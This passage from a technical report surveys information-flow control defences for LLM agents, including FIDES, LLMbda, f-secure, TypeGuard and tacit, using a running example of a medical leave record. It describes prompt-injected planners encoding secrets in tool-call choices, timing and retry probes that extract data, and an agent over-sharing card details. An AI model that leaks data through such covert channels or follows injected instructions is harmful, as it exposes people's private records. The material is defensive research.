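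Garby and colleagues object that this guarantee is weakest where data and control are interchangeable, because a program can then leak data efficiently through its control flow. A choice among eight tools carries up to three bits, so someone who sees ten such calls could receive up to 30 bits, more than enough to encode a date of birth. A planner working normally would probably reveal much less. The danger arises when a planner has read an attacker's text and follows instructions in it to encode a record in its tool calls.

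FIDES can prevent this with trust labels. One of its policies allows a consequential tool call only if no untrusted data influenced the call or its arguments, so an attacker can't steer the sequence of such calls. Unplanned leaks are still possible, such as a cover notice that appears whenever somebody is on medical leave.

### What static tools can establish without a plan

The loop analysis assumes that any tool's output can reach any other tool. *AgentRaft* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) builds a graph with fewer connections. Each node is a function that a tool offers, and an arrow from one function to another means that the first one's output could serve as the second one's input. AgentRaft first discards pairs with incompatible data types, then asks a language model whether the remaining pairs make sense. Lin and colleagues describe the result as an over-approximation of all the valid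 interactions between the agent's tools.

That description can hold only for explicit flows. An implicit flow doesn't need matching types. For example, the agent can read Ana's note and then call `post_cover_notice`, which has no input for the graph to connect. The model that reviews the pairs could also remove a real connection by mistake.

AgentRaft uses the graph to decide what to test. It picks a path from a function that retrieves data to one that sends data out, writes a user request that should make the agent follow it, runs the agent and records what moves between the tools. Several models then vote on whether the agent sent too much, with European, Californian and Chinese privacy law as guidance. Lin and colleagues define the excess as

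over-exposed data = (sent − (needed ∪ requested)) ∩ retrieved

If the manager asks the agent to send Ana's return date to her team and the agent sends her whole record, the note about the operation is over-exposed. Lin and colleagues give a similar example from a real agent. When asked to email a payment date and amount, the agent also sent the credit card number and security code.

AgentRaft's test environment uses 6,675 real tools for data management, software development, office collaboration and social communication. The agent over-exposed data in 57.07% of the potential chains of tool calls, and 65.42% of the data fields it sent were over-exposed. AgentRaft's graph made testing much faster. With 50 generated requests, AgentRaft found 69.15% of the over-exposures, and with 150 it found about 99%. Random requests found about 20% at most after 300 attempts.

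These percentages come from running the agent and having models judge the results. The graph alone shows only that a chain is possible. The requests were written to trigger particular chains, so the figures don't measure how often ordinary users would cause such a leak. By this definition, the cover plan over-exposes nothing, because the four words it sends were not in the data it retrieved.

Static analysis can also examine the ordinary code around the model. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang et al., 2026) uses it to find agent loops that may never end. The paper's tool, IAL-Scan, identifies the model call, the condition for continuing, the tool call and the update to the conversation, even when these are spread across a framework. It then checks whether a limit, such as a maximum number of turns, covers the whole cycle. In one project, the loop continued as long as the model's reply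 included another tool call, and each web search lengthened the conversation.

IAL-Scan reported 74 possible failures in 6,549 repositories, and manual review confirmed 68 of them. It doesn't track labels, but it recovers the parts that the loop analysis needs. A checker could perhaps use them to compute c* for an existing agent if somebody supplied the tools' baselines and clearances.

*TaintP2X*, by He, Wang and colleagues, treats the model's output as untrusted and looks for paths through the application from that output to operations that run code, open files, query a database or contact a server. It recognizes 97 common ways of calling a model and uses a language model to find custom ones. It drops a path if the prompt is fixed text, which no attacker could influence, or if the code properly cleans the output before it reaches the operation.

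TaintP2X found 27 of 35 known vulnerabilities. Two earlier tools found fewer, 17 and 7, partly because they couldn't analyze many of the projects. In 4,772 repositories, TaintP2X reported 101 paths across 75 projects. He et al. submitted 40 issues to developers, who had confirmed seven and fixed five by publication. In an evaluation of the tool's components, 36 of the full version's 114 alarms were false.

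TaintP2X tracks trust, but the same technique could track sensitivity. If `read_leave` were the source, and log files, analytics services and outside model providers were the sinks, it could find places where the application itself copies a leave record to a destination that no tool policy covers. The loop analysis would miss these copies because it includes only tool calls.

He et al. acknowledge that TaintP2X has difficulty analyzing code that an application generates or loads while it runs. Of the 101 paths, 50 end in `exec` or `eval`, the Python functions that run text as code. For those paths, the analysis can show that the application runs what the model writes, but not what that code will do with Ana's record.

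## Tracking labels while the agent runs

A dynamic tracker follows only the current run, so it can allow the canteen notice that the loop analysis rejects. It starts with the request's label and raises that label when labelled data arrives. If the agent reads Ana's record before posting, the label rises to {health} and the tracker blocks the post.

A tracker can also use labels that don't exist until the run. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, for example, uses an email's sender and recipients to infer who may read it. A static check would have to assume that any email returned could be as private as the most private one the mailbox might contain, whereas a tracker can use the addresses on the emails the tool returned.

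### How FIDES labels a conversation

Researchers at Microsoft published FIDES in 2025. It runs the agent loop and gives the context label to every reply from the planner's model. If the reply proposes a tool call, the call and each argument that the planner typed get the same label. FIDES then applies a policy to the labelled call. The tool runs only if the call passes, and its result gets

label(result) = label(call) ⊔ label(a₁) ⊔ … ⊔ label(aₙ) ⊔ label(stored data the tool may read)

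where a₁ to aₙ are the arguments. The result joins the conversation and may raise the context label.

The last term covers files, mailboxes and anything else that tools share. Whatever a tool writes gets the same label as its result. If the agent saves Ana's note to a file, the file is labeled {health}, and a tool that opens it later returns a result labeled {health}. A tool that adds to a file must also count as reading it. Otherwise, adding a public line would replace the {health} label even though the file still contained the note.

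Under FIDES's confidentiality policy, a tool may send out an argument only if everyone who can read the channel is allowed to read that argument. A label can therefore be the set of people allowed to read a piece of data, and data drawn from several sources gets the intersection of their labels. In an example from Microsoft, an agent has read one email that Alex and Priya may see and another that Alex and Marco may see. Only Alex may see a summary of both, so the agent may not decide on its own to send the summary to Marco. If Marco had also been copied on the first email, the agent could send it to him.

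With health as the only category, the start of the manager's cover request looks like this:

| Proposed call | Label of the arguments | Check | Context label afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| `list_staff("support")` | public | allowed | public |
| `read_leave("Ana")` | public | allowed | {health} |
| `notify_occ_health("Ana is having an operation")` | {health} | allowed | {health} |
| `post("#cover", "This team needs cover")` | {health} | refused | {health} |

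The last message contains no health data, but the planner generated it after reading the note, so the message gets the context label. FIDES therefore stops this implicit flow, even though its formal guarantee doesn't cover implicit flows.

In the formal model, a refused call ends the run. The tested version instead reports the refusal to the planner and lets it continue. The conversation keeps its label, whereas in CaMeL's retry loop the planner's next attempt starts with clean labels.

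### Hiding the record from the planner

Once the record is in the conversation, the agent can't write anything to a public channel. To avoid this, when a result would raise the context label, FIDES stores it in a labelled variable, such as `#read_leave_0`. The planner can pass the variable on without reading its contents. When a tool call uses the variable, FIDES substitutes the stored text and checks its label just before the tool runs.

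This table compares what the agent can do after `read_leave("Ana")`, depending on whether the record is visible or hidden:

| Proposed call | Record visible | Record hidden |
|---|---|---|
| send the record to occupational health | allowed | allowed |
| post the record in #cover | refused | refused |
| post "This team needs cover" | refused | allowed |
| post today's canteen menu | refused | allowed |
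| `post_cover_notice()`, which takes no arguments | allowed | allowed |

The cover message is safe in the right-hand column because the planner can't base it on a note it hasn't seen. But without seeing the note, the planner also can't determine whether to send the message. It can query a quarantined model about whether the leave is medical, but FIDES stores the answer in another variable labelled {health}. If the planner then inspects that answer, the context label rises and FIDES blocks the post, unless the policy makes an exception for answers with few possible values. This is the same result as SPA's, but FIDES reaches it only after the agent has read the record.

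The order of calls also matters more than in a written plan. SPA would accept a plan that notifies occupational health inside a medical branch and posts "Leave records checked" after the branch, because the pc returns to public. In FIDES, the planner has to inspect the answer to decide whether to notify occupational health, and the context label never falls during that conversation. The agent would therefore have to post the message before inspecting the answer, when the message wasn't yet true.

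FIDES can label and hide individual fields. If only the reason for the leave is labeled {health}, the planner receives Ana's department and return date, with a variable name in place of the reason. This avoids SPA's problem with one label for a whole record.

Even when fields are hidden, the planner can sometimes learn sensitive information from the structure around them. Suppose `list_medical_leave` returns three names, labeling each one {health} but leaving the list itself public. The planner would see three variable names and could work out that three people are on medical leave. Its context label would still be public, so the list needs the {health} label too.

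A similar leak occurs if a tool chooses a label after reading the data. If it labelled medical notes {health} and holiday notes public, the planner would see Ben's holiday note but only a variable name in place of Ana's note, which would reveal that her leave was medical. Labels that depend on email addresses carry the same risk if the list of recipients is secret.

Nobody appears to have measured how well hiding works for private data. The FIDES experiments created variables only for untrusted results, so sensitive results stayed visible unless they were also untrusted. The right-hand column follows from FIDES's published rules, but the practical drawbacks of hiding data for confidentiality are unknown.

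### What explicit secrecy covers

FIDES's formal guarantee is explicit secrecy, which replays a fixed sequence of calls on different private data. Let d₁ be the stored data at the start of a run, and let g be the combined effect of the calls that the agent made. Explicit secrecy requires that

g(d₁) =ₗ g(d₂) whenever d₁ =ₗ d₂

where =ₗ means that two sets of stored data agree on everything public. The condition has to hold for every starting d₁ and at every point in the run.

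An equivalent version requires that someone who already knows which calls the agent made cannot rule out any set of private records by looking at the public results. The definition excludes timing and the length of network messages, and assumes that the model always gives the same reply to the same conversation.

Suppose a tool called `publish_absences` read the leave records and posted them itself. Replaying the call with different records would change what is posted to the channel, so the run would violate explicit secrecy. But the tool's arguments could all be public, so a policy that checked only arguments would allow the call. The deployer would have to forbid the tool by name.

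Taken literally, the definition permits a more obvious leak. It treats files, mailboxes and channels as data but the conversation as part of the program, so the arguments of each call stay fixed during the replay. If the planner reads Ana's note and copies it into a post, the replay posts the same text whatever the records contain, and the run satisfies the definition. FIDES would still refuse the post because its argument is labeled {health}. The label rules, which are stricter here than the definition, therefore protect against copying through the conversation.

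The designers left out data-dependent control flow mainly to keep the agent useful. They also argue that explicit secrecy, combined with rules about acceptable call sequences, is enough to stop most practical prompt injections.

The usefulness argument for ignoring control flow seems weaker for FIDES than for a tracker that ignores the context. FIDES already refuses every public post that the planner writes after the record enters its context. Ignoring control flow therefore prevents the refusal only of calls such as `post_cover_notice()` and posts whose text comes from a variable with a public label. FIDES also labels the call itself and uses that label to check trust. A deployer could also compare the sensitivity part of the label with the tool's clearance. This check would correctly refuse `post_cover_notice()` when the record was visible and correctly allow it when the record was hidden.

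Garby and colleagues object that control flow can leak data efficiently, and that ignoring some flows on purpose makes a tracker's decisions hard to audit. A reviewer who examines a run can't tell whether the tracker allowed a value because the designers judged it harmless or because a secret escaped. Garby and colleagues prefer to track every flow and make each exception a visible instruction in the program.

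### The LLMbda calculus

Their alternative is LLMbda (pronounced "L-L-Em-da"), a small programming language based on the lambda calculus, a minimal language in which programs are built from functions. Every value has a label, and so does the current conversation with the model. Four operations use the conversation:

| Operation | Effect | Allowed if | Conversation label afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
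| `send` | adds a message | pc ⊑ conversation label | joined with every label in the message |
| `recv` | gets a reply and runs it | pc ⊑ conversation label | unchanged by the reply itself |
| `fork` | runs a step on a temporary copy | always | restored to what it was before |
| `clear` | empties the conversation | pc ⊑ conversation label | the pc |

A reply may be data or code in the same language, and the interpreter evaluates either one with the pc set to the conversation's label. Suppose the conversation contains Ana's note and the model replies with code that posts "This team needs cover". The text is a literal in the reply, so it gets the conversation's label, {health}. If the posting tool accepts only public text, the run stops. A check inside `post_cover_notice` would also stop the call, because even a constant in the tool's own code gets the pc's label. Garby and colleagues note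 that removing one join from their rule for function calls would make LLMbda ignore control flow, as FIDES does.

The condition on `send` prevents a leak through messages that a program doesn't send. In this example, `ask` is a `send` followed by a `recv`, `medical` is {health} and the conversation is public:

```
if medical == "yes":
    send("Someone in support needs cover")
reply = ask("Does support need cover?")
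```

If Ana is on holiday, the program skips the `send`, and the conversation stays public. The model's "no" would then also be public, so the agent could post it. This is Fenton's example with a conversation in place of a variable. LLMbda prevents the leak by stopping the medical run at `send`, because {health} may not flow to a public conversation.

The program can avoid the halt by sending a message labelled {health} before the branch. It may then add the second message inside the branch, since the conversation is already labelled {health}. The reply will have that label in both runs, so the agent can use it but can't post it publicly.

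### Forking and clearing a conversation

If a program asks about Ana's leave record and then about her payslip in one conversation, the second answer gets the label {health, pay}. The program can keep the labels apart by asking each question in its own fork:

```
medical = fork(ask("Is this leave medical? yes/no", record))
band    = fork(ask("Which salary band is this?", payslip))
```

If the main conversation is public, `medical` is labelled {health} and `band` is labelled {pay}. Each fork's messages disappear when the fork ends, so the main conversation stays public and the agent can still use it to write the canteen notice. FIDES gets a similar result by hiding the records, but in LLMbda the program controls which questions are separated.

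A fork starts with the messages and label of the conversation it copies. If the main conversation contains Ana's note, an answer about her payslip will be labeled {health, pay} even inside a fork. To avoid this, the program can call `clear` in the fork before asking about the payslip. Garby and colleagues build their quarantined model this way.

A long-running agent can move from a private task to a public one by clearing its main conversation. The cleared conversation takes the program counter (pc) label, so it becomes public if the decision to clear doesn't depend on a secret. The planner loses what it has read, but the program keeps its labelled variables.

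A model can't use `clear` to remove its own label. If the conversation contains Ana's note, any code in the model's reply runs under {health}, so a `clear` in that code leaves an empty conversation labelled {health}. Only the surrounding program, running under a public pc, can return the conversation to public.

Programs can also check whether a value's label may flow to another label. The result could leak information if the value's label differs between runs. Suppose a value is labeled {health} in one run and {pay} in another, and the program checks whether it may flow to {health}. The result is yes in the first run and no in the second, so it must not be public. LLMbda gives the result the label that the program checked against, here {health}. Anyone cleared for {health} can already tell the two values apart, because they can see the first one. If they can't see the value in either run,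 the result is no both times.

### The noninterference theorem

LLMbda's main theorem covers every program in the language, including agents that run code written by a model. It concerns an observer at some level m, who can see only values whose labels may flow to m. Two programs are indistinguishable at that level, written ~ₘ, if they differ only inside values the observer can't see, and the same notation applies to conversations. For a conversation C and a program e, ⟦pc ⊢ C, e⟧ₘ gives the probability of each final view the observer might have. These probabilities may add up to less than 1 because some runs may never finish.

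For every m and every pc, the theorem states that

if C₀ ~ₘ C₁ and e₀ ~ₘ e₁, then ⟦pc ⊢ C₀, e₀⟧ₘ ⌣ ⟦pc ⊢ C₁, e₁⟧ₘ

Two sets of probabilities μ and ν are compatible, written μ ⌣ ν, if taking the larger of the two probabilities for each view gives a total of no more than 1. The two programs could then come to look identical to the observer just by finishing more often.

The noisy quarantined model from earlier outputs "yes" for 95% of medical notes and 5% of holiday notes. Without a tracker, the probability of a message is 0.95 for a medical note and 0.05 for a holiday note. The larger of the two probabilities is 0.95 for sending a message and also 0.95 for sending none. These add up to 1.9, so the runs aren't compatible, and no program in LLMbda can behave like this when the channel is public and the note is labeled {health}.

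If both programs always finish, compatible probabilities must be equal, and the theorem becomes ordinary probabilistic noninterference. If some runs don't finish, the difference is limited by how often that happens:

Δ(μ, ν) ≤ (div(μ) + div(ν)) / 2

Here div is the probability that a run doesn't finish, and Δ is half the sum of the differences between the probabilities of each final view. Suppose a program fails to finish in 2% of runs when Ana's leave is medical and 6% when it is a holiday. The bound is (0.02 + 0.06) / 2 = 0.04. These probabilities reach it exactly:

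| Outcome | Medical leave | Holiday | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| finishes with a message | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.06 |
| finishes without a message | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| doesn't finish | 0.02 | 0.06 | left out of Δ |

Half the sum of 0.06 and 0.02 is 0.04. The programs are compatible because the larger probabilities for the two finished outcomes, 0.50 and 0.50, add up to 1.

The bound is an average, so a single outcome can differ by more than 0.04, as the first row does. Suppose medical leave and a holiday are equally likely, and an observer guesses "medical" after seeing a message and "holiday" otherwise. The observer is right 53% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

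The bound is much less reassuring when the tracker itself stops the runs. If LLMbda runs the cover plan for Ana and the quarantined model makes no mistakes, the run always stops at the post when her leave is medical and always finishes when she is on holiday. The probabilities of not finishing are 1 and 0, so the bound is 0.5, even though an observer can tell from the halt that her leave is medical. The result is therefore most useful for programs that rarely fail a check, which gives a deployer a reason to reject bad plans before they start.

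The proof constructs ω from an imaginary interpreter that skips any step the observer shouldn't see and puts an empty value in its place. In the cover plan, this interpreter would skip the post inside the medical branch and continue. It behaves identically for two programs that differ only in hidden values, because it never uses those values. It also finishes at least as often as the real interpreter for each view. Its probabilities are therefore at least as large as those of both programs, as compatibility requires.

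### What the Lean proof covers

Garby and colleagues wrote the language's rules, interpreter and proofs in Lean 4, the proof assistant also used for GIF. Lean checks the noninterference theorem and a second theorem that the interpreter's results have exactly the probabilities the formal rules assign to them. LLMbda also has an instruction for marking untrusted data as trusted, and the proof shows that using it can't weaken the protection of secrets.

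The theorem makes no assumption about how the interpreter turns a model's reply into code, so even a reply written by an attacker can't break it. It does depend on other assumptions:

- The model's replies follow a fixed probability distribution that depends only on the current conversation. A provider that remembered earlier conversations would break this assumption, because `clear` empties only the messages that the agent sends.
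- Data has the right label when it enters the program, as SPA and ACE also assume.
- The tools that send data out check its label first. LLMbda has no built-in list of sinks, so whoever writes the tools has to include these checks.

The proof doesn't cover the code that contacts the model over the network. It treats that code as some fixed way of producing replies. Even with the theorem, the provider can read Ana's note if the agent sends it to them.

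A larger gap concerns tools that act during the run. LLMbda treats the outside world as a value that tools change and the program returns at the end, and the theorem compares only these final results. But if a real agent posts three messages to a channel and then stops, people there have already seen them. Garby and colleagues list this simplified treatment of tools and data sources as a limitation. In their experiments, ordinary Python code copied the final state back into a simulated bank after each run, so the problem didn't arise.

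### Labels in Microsoft's Agent Framework

Microsoft announced in *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (May 2026) that Agent Framework, its software for building agents, now includes FIDES. The framework labels every piece of content, carries the labels through tool calls and checks policies before a sensitive tool runs.

In its documentation, Microsoft describes the feature as experimental and recommends using it in addition to general safety practices. Content is labeled trusted or untrusted, and its confidentiality is labeled public, private or user identity. These confidentiality labels are broader than the categories used here. Ana's leave record and her payslip would presumably both be private, so the labels alone wouldn't stop a tool cleared for one from receiving the other. A company that needs to keep health and pay data separate would have to extend the labels or add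 its own checks.

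## Checking generated code in pieces and releasing data on purpose

An agent can also write its program in fragments. The planner writes a few lines, a checker analyzes them, the lines run, and the planner writes more. The check covers every path through a fragment, as it would for a complete plan, but it starts from the labels known so far, including those that earlier fragments produced.

### What the checker learns between fragments

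Suppose the planner begins the cover request like this:

```
staff = list_staff("support")                # public
notes = read_file("handover.txt")            # baseline {health, pay}
```

The shared drive holds every kind of document, so the deployer gave `read_file` the baseline {health, pay}. A check of the whole plan would have to use that baseline. Once the fragment has run, the checker has the label stored with this particular file, which is public, and the planner has the names Ana and Ben. The checker would now allow `post("#cover", notes)`, which it had to refuse before the agent opened the file. (As with any label that arrives during a run, this is safe only if the label itself doesn't depend on a secret.)

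The notes mention that Ben is at his desk, so the planner's second fragment reads only one record:

```
record  = read_leave("Ana")                  # {health}
medical = quarantined_model("Is this leave medical? yes/no", record)
```

If the agent shows the planner the answer and it is "yes", the third fragment is a single line:

```
post("#cover", "This team needs cover")
```

If the answer is "no", the planner writes nothing more. As in an interleaved agent, the branch occurs when the planner chooses whether to write this fragment, so it does not appear in the code being checked. A static analysis covers every path through the code it receives, but not the code the planner would have written for a different record.

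The decision to write a fragment must therefore carry the context label. The fragment's pc and literals start at that label, here {health}, so the checker refuses the post. If the agent had hidden the answer from the planner, the pc would have stayed public. But the planner could then have used the answer only in a visible `if`, which the ordinary pc rule catches.

The checker has the text of a fragment before it runs, so it can examine both arms of a branch and detect a leak like Fenton's in advance. But it can't undo what earlier fragments did. If the second fragment had already notified occupational health, refusing the third would leave the request half done.

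### One tool call at a time

*System-Level Defense against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Wu, Cecchetti and Xiao, 2024) described an early system of this type, f-secure (short for "flow-secure"). Each of its fragments is one step. The planner fills in a form with the step's number, an instruction, the tool or model to use, the inputs and the expected output. An input can be a reference to an earlier result. A security monitor checks the form, ordinary code runs the step, and the planner receives the updated list of steps before it writes the next one.

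The labels in f-secure record only trust. The monitor shows the planner the trusted parts of a result and withholds the rest. In one example, the user wants the agent to read emails about budgets and notify a manager if any budget exceeds $1,000. The search returns two emails from colleagues, with budgets of $724 and $1,024, and one from an attacker. The planner receives only the colleagues' emails and correctly decides to send the notification. This decision is an implicit branch, but it depends only on trusted data.

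Each step gets a trust label of its own:

label(stepᵢ) = label(prompt) ⊔ label(steps 1 to i−1) ⊔ labels of the results it refers to

This works like the context label, with "untrusted" as the more restrictive label. Wu and colleagues prove a guarantee about π, the sequence of steps that the agent takes for a request q:

Pr[π | q, Q₁] = Pr[π | q, Q₂]

whenever the sets of information Q₁ and Q₂ differ only in untrusted items. An attacker's text therefore can't change the probability of any sequence of steps, which rules out implicit as well as explicit flows into the planner's choices.

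When a step fails, the monitor asks the planner for a new step, which may leave a gap. An attacker whose file is being processed may be able to make the step fail and so change what the planner writes next. Wu and colleagues exclude attacks that only make a tool or model unavailable, but here a failure would also change the plan. The attacker would control one yes-or-no fact per failure, far less than a paragraph of instructions.

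Before a step runs, f-secure checks only the step's format, such as whether the fields have the right types and the references are well formed. It does not check whether data may be sent out. If the deployer trusts the personnel system, the planner receives Ana's whole record, and no rule prevents it from posting the record in #cover. Protecting private data would require a second label and a test at each tool.

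### Programs that call the planner again

*Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) describes TypeGuard (called Elba in the paper's current version), a system in which a fragment can be a whole program. TypeGuard is a library for Haskell, a programming language in which a program's type shows what effects it can have, such as writing a file or contacting a server.

A developer calls a function named `agent` with a prompt, a list of functions the model may use, and the type the result must have. The model writes a Haskell program, which runs only if the compiler confirms that it has that type. If the type is `Int`, for example, the program can only calculate a whole number. A program that also tried to delete files would have a different type, so the compiler would reject it.

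Type checking can fully enforce some trust rules before the code runs. In one example, an agent compiles a bibliography that may contain only entries from DBLP, a database of computer science papers. The function that fetches an entry returns a value of type `Trusted Bib`, and the function that writes to the bibliography accepts only that type. The model's code can sort and filter these entries but cannot create them.

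TypeGuard handles sensitivity labels with LIO, an existing Haskell library that checks labels at run time. An LIO computation has a current label, which rises whenever the program reads labelled data. A write fails if data with the current label isn't allowed to flow to the write's destination. The compiler therefore checks that the model's program reads and writes only through LIO, but not that each write will succeed. For example, a program that reads Ana's record and then tries to post the canteen menu will compile, but the post will fail at run time because reading the record raised the current label.

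To look at a result before deciding what to do, a program calls `agent` again and puts the result in the new prompt. In the Python-like notation used here, the cover request could become:

```
record = read_leave("Ana")                   # current label: {health}
agent("Post in #cover if this leave is medical: " + record)
```

The new program runs as part of the same computation, so it starts under {health}. If the model writes a single line that posts "This team needs cover", LIO stops it. LIO covers branches inside a program in the same way, because the program has to read a private value before testing it. This is less precise than a pc, which falls again after a branch.

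A program can keep its current label from rising by using `toLabeled`, which runs a nested computation separately and returns the result as a sealed value. This resembles `fork` in LLMbda. The nested computation can be an agent with tools, so it could read Ana's record and notify occupational health itself, whereas a quarantined model could only return text. The nested computation's type may be stricter than the outer program's, but not more permissive.

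Zhou and colleagues prove that calls to `agent` don't weaken the guarantees of the host language. They allow each call a limited depth of nested calls, and define an ordinary function aₙ that does the work of a call with depth n:

a₀ = no result

aₙ₊₁ = the result of the generated program, with every nested call replaced by some aₘ with m ≤ n, if the program passes the type check; otherwise no result

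Replacing every agent call in this way, starting from the innermost, gives an ordinary program of the same type that makes the same tool calls. Any guarantee that the type system gives about the tool calls of every ordinary program of that type therefore also holds for the agent. For health data, this means the agent is as safe as LIO and the labels the tools supply. The proof treats the model as a fixed function from prompts to programs, while LLMbda's main theorem also covers replies that vary between runs.

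TypeGuard also closes the retry channel described earlier. The model can retry only after a compiler error, which occurs before any of the fragment's tools run. A label error during execution ends the run.

The types do not restrict what goes to the model's provider, because a call to `agent` does not count as an effect. In the example above, the provider receives Ana's record in the prompt. To prevent this, a deployer would have to run the model locally or check the label of each prompt.

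### Values that stay sealed between turns

Odersky, Zhao and colleagues (2026) present a system called tacit in *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents*. They count the cloud model's provider among the adversaries and assume that the model, which writes the code, may be cooperating fully with an attacker. They trust the compiler, the tool library, the software that runs the code and, optionally, a local model that may read private data.

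The agent submits snippets of Scala 3, and variables from earlier snippets remain available. To perform an effect, such as writing a file or sending a message, code needs a capability, which is a value that represents permission, such as a connection to a particular server. Scala's experimental capture checking records in a function's type which capabilities the function can use. A function that can use none is called pure, and it can calculate but can't perform effects.

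Private data arrives in a wrapper named `Classified`, and code can process the contents only with a pure function:

```
val medical = chat("Is this leave medical?", record)   // Classified
medical.map(m => m == "yes")                           // accepted
medical.map(m => if m == "yes" then
    post("#cover", "This team needs cover"))           // refused
```

Here `chat` sends the record to the local model and returns its answer in the same wrapper. The compiler rejects the last statement because the function inside it needs a capability to post. A plain `if medical` also fails because the wrapper isn't a true-or-false value. Code that can test the answer can't also act on it, so the compiler prevents implicit flows without a pc.

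The next snippet doesn't need a special starting label, because the planner never receives the private value. If the snippet prints `medical`, the user's terminal shows "yes", but the agent receives only `Classified(****)`. `medical` remains available in later turns and stays wrapped. Capabilities, however, expire at the end of the block that requested them, and the compiler rejects code that tries to keep one for later.

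The remaining checks happen at run time, when the library tests whether a file is in a permitted directory and whether a server or command is on an approved list. The library also turns exceptions into ordinary failure values, which can go inside the wrapper, because a function could otherwise reveal something about a record by crashing on it.

Odersky and colleagues don't cover leaks through timing or through programs that never finish. Their example is an agent that leaks one bit by making a calculation take longer for some secrets, but an agent in an ongoing session can send many snippets. It could send code that runs slowly if Ana returns after day 4, measure the delay and choose its next test based on the result, like the retry loop that found her return date in three attempts. This matters more for tacit than for SPA, because tacit is supposed to resist a hostile model and lets that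 model keep trying.

Scala's underlying system for tracking capabilities has machine-checked proofs, but Odersky and colleagues say a further proof is needed that the restricted language they use for agents has the properties they want. The wrapper also doesn't distinguish between kinds of private data, such as health and pay, so a deployer who needed that distinction would have to add separate types or access checks.

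The three systems respond differently to the same attempts:

| What the agent does with Ana's record | f-secure | TypeGuard with LIO | tacit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner reads the record, then posts the cover message | allowed, if the record is trusted | stops at the post | can't happen, because the planner sees a placeholder |
| Code branches on a sealed answer and posts | can't happen, because a step has no branches | stops at the post | refused before the fragment runs |
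| Code keeps the record sealed and posts the canteen menu | allowed | allowed | allowed |

In the second row, TypeGuard's run stops only when the leave is medical, so anyone who notices the halt learns that the leave is medical. The compiler rejects the tacit snippet whatever the record contains.

### Declassification and endorsement

Neither TypeGuard nor tacit can complete the cover request without an exception, because whether the message appears depends on health data. If the company still wants the message, somebody has to authorize a flow that the labels forbid.

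Declassification lowers a value's sensitivity label. The company might decide, for instance, that the yes-or-no answer about support may become public. Endorsement raises a value's trust label. Suppose the booking tool for agency workers accepts only trusted dates, and Ana typed her return date herself. Someone in personnel could compare it with a doctor's certificate and endorse it. In the notation for combined labels, with c for confidentiality and i for integrity, the two operations are:

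declassify: (c, i) → (c′, i), where c′ is less restrictive than c

endorse: (c, i) → (c, i′), where i′ is more trusted than i

A value may need both endorsement and declassification. If the booking tool belongs to an outside agency with no clearance for health data, Ana's return date has to be endorsed by checking it against a certificate, and also declassified before it is sent to the agency. Neither step can replace the other, because reliability and privacy are separate properties.

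The choice of which value to relabel also matters. Declassifying `medical` releases one answer, while declassifying `record` would allow every later step to publish anything in it, including the name of the operation.

### Who authorizes a release

When the need arises, the user can decide whether to release data. Zhou and colleagues suggest that an agent could ask the user for confirmation when a policy blocks an action. In tacit, the manager can read the real answer on her own terminal and then write, "Post that we need cover." Her new request depends on Ana's record, but she made the decision herself, and the agent doesn't receive the reason.

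People often approve such requests without reading them carefully. Odersky and colleagues call the problem confirmation fatigue, and Zhou and colleagues point to the long shell commands that the coding agent Claude Code asks its users to approve. In an experiment by Wu and colleagues, a user of another agent, SecGPT, approved an email that sent private budget details to an attacker. The task already involved sending an email, so the request looked normal. A useful prompt for the manager would have to state the consequence, as in "Everyone in the company will be able to infer that someone in support is on medical leave." Even then, her permission to read leave records may not cover publishing what they imply.

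A fixed policy shifts the decision to the tool's author. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, an agent sends a direct message summarizing an outside email. The messaging tool first requires that no untrusted data has influenced the program calling it, because otherwise an attacker could choose the recipient. It then uses a privilege that only it has to release the text despite the text's untrusted origin. The paper calls this declassification, but in this report's terms, the tool endorses the text for a single use.

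The company could write a similar tool for the cover request. It would accept a {health} answer, post four fixed words if the answer was "yes", and reject anything else. Someone could review it once, and users wouldn't see any prompts. But the rule would also apply where it shouldn't, such as to a team of one person.

The planner can also authorize a release, and the timing of that decision matters a lot. In Randori, the agent that Garby and colleagues built in LLMbda, the planner writes its program while practicing on artificial data. When the user asks the agent to follow the instructions in a file, the planner can include an endorsement of the file's contents. An attacker can't use text in the file to persuade the planner to add that endorsement, because the planner hasn't read the text. A planner that decided after reading the file might be following a request in it.

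Deciding early doesn't make the file safe, because once the agent endorses its contents, any instruction planted there is trusted too. A reviewer can at least find the endorsement in the program and check whether the user's request justified it.

### What a yes-or-no answer can reveal

FIDES can make an exception based on how much information an answer can carry. According to *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, it adds type information to its labels and can force the quarantined model to answer in a fixed format. The label can then record, for example, that an answer came from health data and can only be "yes" or "no". A policy may declassify or endorse that answer because it can carry so little information.

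An answer with k possible values carries at most log₂ k bits, so a yes-or-no answer carries at most one. The average amount depends on how predictable the answer is. If a fraction p of the staff records would give "yes", the average is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits

This average is 1 bit when p is one half and about 0.29 bits when p is 5%. The low average does little to protect Ana. If only 5% of employees are on medical leave, a correct "yes" about her raises a colleague's estimate of the probability that she is on leave from 5% to 100%.

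Several answers can reveal much more than one. Suppose Ana will return on one of the next 1,024 days, numbered from 0 to 1,023. Each number can be written with ten binary digits. If a program releases the answers to ten questions, one about each digit, they identify the exact day. No question depends on an earlier answer, so the planner can write all ten in advance.

| Correct answers released about one record | Most they can reveal | Possibilities they can distinguish |
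|---|---|---|
| One | 1 bit | 2 |
| The same question ten times | 1 bit | 2 |
| Ten different questions | 10 bits | 2¹⁰ = 1,024 |

If the model gives the wrong answer 5% of the time, whichever answer is correct, one reply carries at most 1 − H(0.05), or about 0.71 bits. Asking again can recover most of the rest if the mistakes are independent.

A policy applied to each answer separately would allow all ten questions. To limit the total, the agent would have to count the bits released about each record, including those released in response to earlier requests and other users. This count would be conservative, since ten copies of one answer would count as ten bits unless the agent recognized the repetition.

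The number of bits is a poor measure of risk for untrusted data too. A single "yes" in reply to "Is this invoice genuine?" may be enough to send a payment to a criminal.

Garby and colleagues' objection about audits also applies to this exception. They add that FIDES's evaluation didn't use it, so its effects in practice are unknown.

### Why endorsement leaves secrets protected

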